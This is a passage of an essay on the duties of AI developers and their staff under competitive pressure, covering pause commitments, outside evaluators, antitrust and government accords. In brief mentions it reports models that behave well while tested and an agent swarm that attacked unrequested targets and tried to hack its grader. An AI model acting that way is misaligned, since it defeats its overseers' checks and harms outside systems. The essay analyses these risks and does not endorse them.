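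The most practical reply is that stigma would disproportionately drive away the staff who worry most about extinction. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are very worried about it. Condemnation will probably hurt those 200 most, because they already half believe it. If 100 of them leave, along with 40 of the other 800, the worried share of the staff falls from 20% to about 12%. The company would then have fewer people likely to object to a dangerous launch, and could soon fill the vacancies.

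This is a strong defence of safety staff, whom Miller also condemns, but a much weaker one of pretraining researchers. A company that struggled to hire pretraining researchers would have to slow down, however worried the remaining ones were. Stigma could do some good if it attached to that kind of work rather than to everyone at the company. Coxon took a gentler approach, asking researchers whether they should carry on working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

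### When would insiders leave?

Coxon left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win grew, and he didn't wait for proof that Anthropic had done anything wrong. Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing honestly in public. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes simply to admit it and go. He thinks a more likely reason for leaving is that he could do better work elsewhere. He is trying to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably give up the job and see his shares lose their value.

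Zeteo reports that Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn" his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance that humanity survives. He is probably sincere, but hardly any employee will ever be able to change the odds that much. A harder test is whether people would give up a fortune to lower the risk by one in 500,000, which would still save 16,000 lives on average.

Holden Karnofsky would want to stop if a very dangerous AI showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm, and would weigh the politics of a pause if the signs were unclear. He doesn't think any particular level of ability should trigger a pause. Speaking for himself, he said there would be no good reason to stop, however capable the AI was, if developers had a strong case that it wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm.

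Karnofsky's clearest condition for stopping depends on seeing signs of bad intentions in a model. Coxon told Axios that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, so a dangerous model might behave well until nobody could stop it. Karnofsky would then face the unclear case, in which he might reasonably carry on. Someone who accepts the objection and still takes the job could choose a condition that doesn't require reading a model's intentions, such as the company launching a system that its own safety team opposed. She could tell a friend outside the industry what the condition is before her first day, when she has no shares to lose.

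## What would a developer that carries on owe everyone else?

A company can decide in advance when it would stop, just as an employee can decide when she would quit. If competition is its only excuse for carrying on, it owes that decision to the people it endangers, because a lesser-evil justification covers only what the emergency makes necessary. The hiker in Feinberg's example may burn the furniture in someone else's cabin to survive a blizzard, but not an antique table when there is firewood beside the stove. He may not take the silver or stay for two weeks after the snow melts, and he still owes the owner for the furniture he burned.

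A developer may lower the risk by staying in the race if a less careful rival would otherwise win. Even then, competition excuses only the risks the developer has to take to prevent something worse. The developer should still make its own systems as safe as it can, tell people about the danger, support limits that bind every developer, and stop once carrying on no longer lowers the risk.

### What the competition excuses

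In the earlier example, a careful developer with a 10% risk and a one-in-three chance of winning lowered the overall risk from 20% to 16.7%. Suppose a precaution would cut its own risk to 7% but slow it down, so that its chance of winning fell to 31%. The overall risk would then be

(0.31 × 7%) + (0.69 × 20%) = 16.0%,

and the developer should take the precaution. This remains true until its chance of winning falls below about 26%.

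So a developer that wants to skip a precaution has to do more than point out that its rivals skip it. It has to show that taking the precaution would reduce its lead so much that everyone would be in more danger. That may be true of a year's delay, but it is hardly ever true of publishing an incident report. Lower profits don't excuse skipping a precaution either, unless the developer needs the money to keep up.

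A developer that carries on should publish its own estimate of the danger, its test results and its accidents, because people who never agreed to a risk can't object to it, or ask their government to act, if they don't know about it. It can keep back details that would help rivals or criminals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI should have told the public about those warnings itself.

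A developer that blames competition also has to support rules that would end it. If it lobbies against such rules, it undermines its own excuse by helping to preserve the competition it blames. It may oppose a badly written law, but it should propose a better one.

The excuse no longer holds if the other developers stop, or would stop if this one did. It also fails if the developer's presence makes things worse, as it did in the example once its rivals hurried so much that their risk passed 25%. Shareholders are poor judges of when the excuse has failed, so the developer should say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let someone without a stake in the company assess that evidence.

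### "We will pause if the others do"

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if everyone else does. A company that makes one gives up nothing if its rivals carry on, and if all the leading developers made one sincerely, they could all stop. But they might also never stop, because each could wait for the others to go first. The American states that agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote faced the same problem. Their agreement takes effect only once its members hold a majority of the electors, so no state has to go first. Developers would similarly need to agree on a date or trigger for stopping, and on what counts as a pause.

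Developers would also need to check on one another. In the earlier assurance game, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 58% sure that its rival will too. The risk is that the rival secretly carries on. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the honest developer to rejoin the race without losing anything, that developer needs to be only 41% sure of its rival. If the inspectors' chance rises to 90%, it needs to be only 12% sure.

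Inspections can help even in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gets 90 by racing alone, 80 if both hold back and 63 if both race. If the rival would start racing once it discovered cheating, a developer does better on average by holding back than by cheating when the chance of being caught early is above 10/27, or about 37%, even without fines.

These figures depend on inspectors knowing what to look for. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a data centre full of specialised chips, but an idea that makes training ten times cheaper could be written down in a notebook, so someone would have to monitor the research as well as the hardware.

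### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Researchers have agreed to pause risky work before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria able to live in the human gut might acquire genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that researchers it funded had to follow.

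The moratorium shows that people in a competitive field can stop before an accident when its leading researchers ask them to. Several of those who signed the letter wanted to do such experiments themselves. But the field was small and relied largely on public grants. A scientist who cheated would have gained little from results he couldn't publish, and nobody had a trillion-dollar company to protect. The scientists were also giving up particular experiments for months, whereas an AI developer would be giving up its next main product. An advanced AI might also be harder to contain than a weakened bacterium, because it could actively look for a way out.

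The scientists had made these decisions largely among themselves. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected and held up some of this research at Harvard for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel allowed the work to go ahead with extra precautions, which suggests that giving the public a say need not lead to a permanent ban.

### Amodei's plan

Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Dario Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By 12 September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

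Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The breach did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

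His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
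- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators. Puel calls this the first time a developer has promised to act without waiting for the others, but considers the measures modest. They do not in themselves slow anything down, but they would provide some of the inspection that a conditional commitment needs. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

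Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Studying the weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His point about research is plausible, but governments could have spent three years learning to inspect data centres and negotiating with China, neither of which required a dangerous model. He also hopes to gain this extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A developer that relies on the defence from competition can't make that a condition of slowing down, because a company may have to give up some profit to avoid endangering people unnecessarily.

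### Are companies already free to slow down?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Axios reported that Altman had already said, after the Hugging Face breach, that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He argued that they are the frontier, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want it. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and said that product liability and market pressure already discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar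 tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone, and Amodei's essay doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so. Sacks's faith in liability is less convincing, because liability makes a company careful only about harms it can be made to pay for. A company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than $2 trillion, and nobody could sue after human extinction. His advice that the companies agree not to build superintelligence may also conflict with antitrust law.

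Five days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They are suing under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and want triple damages and a court order. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and their complaint contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

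The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, since nobody promised a particular delay. But the suit could make companies more cautious about talking to one another. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

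The obstacle is real and can explain why developers haven't agreed on a joint limit, but it doesn't excuse a developer for skipping a precaution it could manage alone.

### Who checks the developers?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf says he believes that Amodei is sincere but denies that developers should set the pace. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them once they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them to end up applying for jobs there. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its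 client Enron.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is a partial answer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

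The right to publish is a considerable power, because a government or a customer would find it hard to ignore a critical report from inside the company. But Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its regulators. Six people also can't watch everything at a company with thousands of staff, so the arrangement will be better at checking particular promises than at finding dangers nobody has thought of.

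### Standards, laws and talks with China

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it only "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

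Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. It would be weaker than FINRA, which a government agency supervises and which brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The new body would have no government oversight, and its planners didn't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

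The companies had first tried to set up a regulator with the government. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for one, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Meta and Nvidia later signed the accord. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how fear of cyberattacks pushed the government into improvised regulation twice last summer, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. In the European Union, strict liability for defective products extends to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. This liability gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but has the same limits as the liability Sacks relies on.

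The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.

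### Do these measures meet the duties?

There is a good case that the steps taken so far are substantial. Within about two months of Amodei's essay, outside evaluators were working inside two of the leading developers with the right to publish their findings. A developer's promise to pause isn't believable until somebody can check it, and building that ability takes time. The scientists of 1974 also needed two years to go from a letter to official guidelines.

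The case that the gamble remains is stronger. None of the voluntary measures limits how capable a company's systems may be or gives outsiders the power to stop the company. If better oversight lowered the careful developer's risk from 10% to 8% and its rivals' from 20% to 18%, the overall risk would fall from 16.7% to 14.7%. That would save 160 million lives in expectation, but the risk would still be about one in seven, compared with one in six in Russian roulette.

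The companies have made the most progress on disclosure, although they still control part of what evaluators may publish. They have done less to support binding limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules, but Meta's chief executive publicly opposed a regulator. A company that opposes one can't also plead that competition leaves it no choice. Their record is weakest on stopping, since neither Amodei's essay nor the accord specifies a level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

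Anthropic or OpenAI could go further by publishing a conditional commitment that names the developers who must join, the work that would stop, the starting date and the evaluators who would check. The plaintiffs' lawyers would probably call this another offer to collude. The company could ask the Justice Department whether it would object, as American firms may do before working with competitors, but a favourable answer wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. Sending the same terms to Congress as a draft bill would be safer, since rivals who stop because a law requires it haven't formed a cartel.
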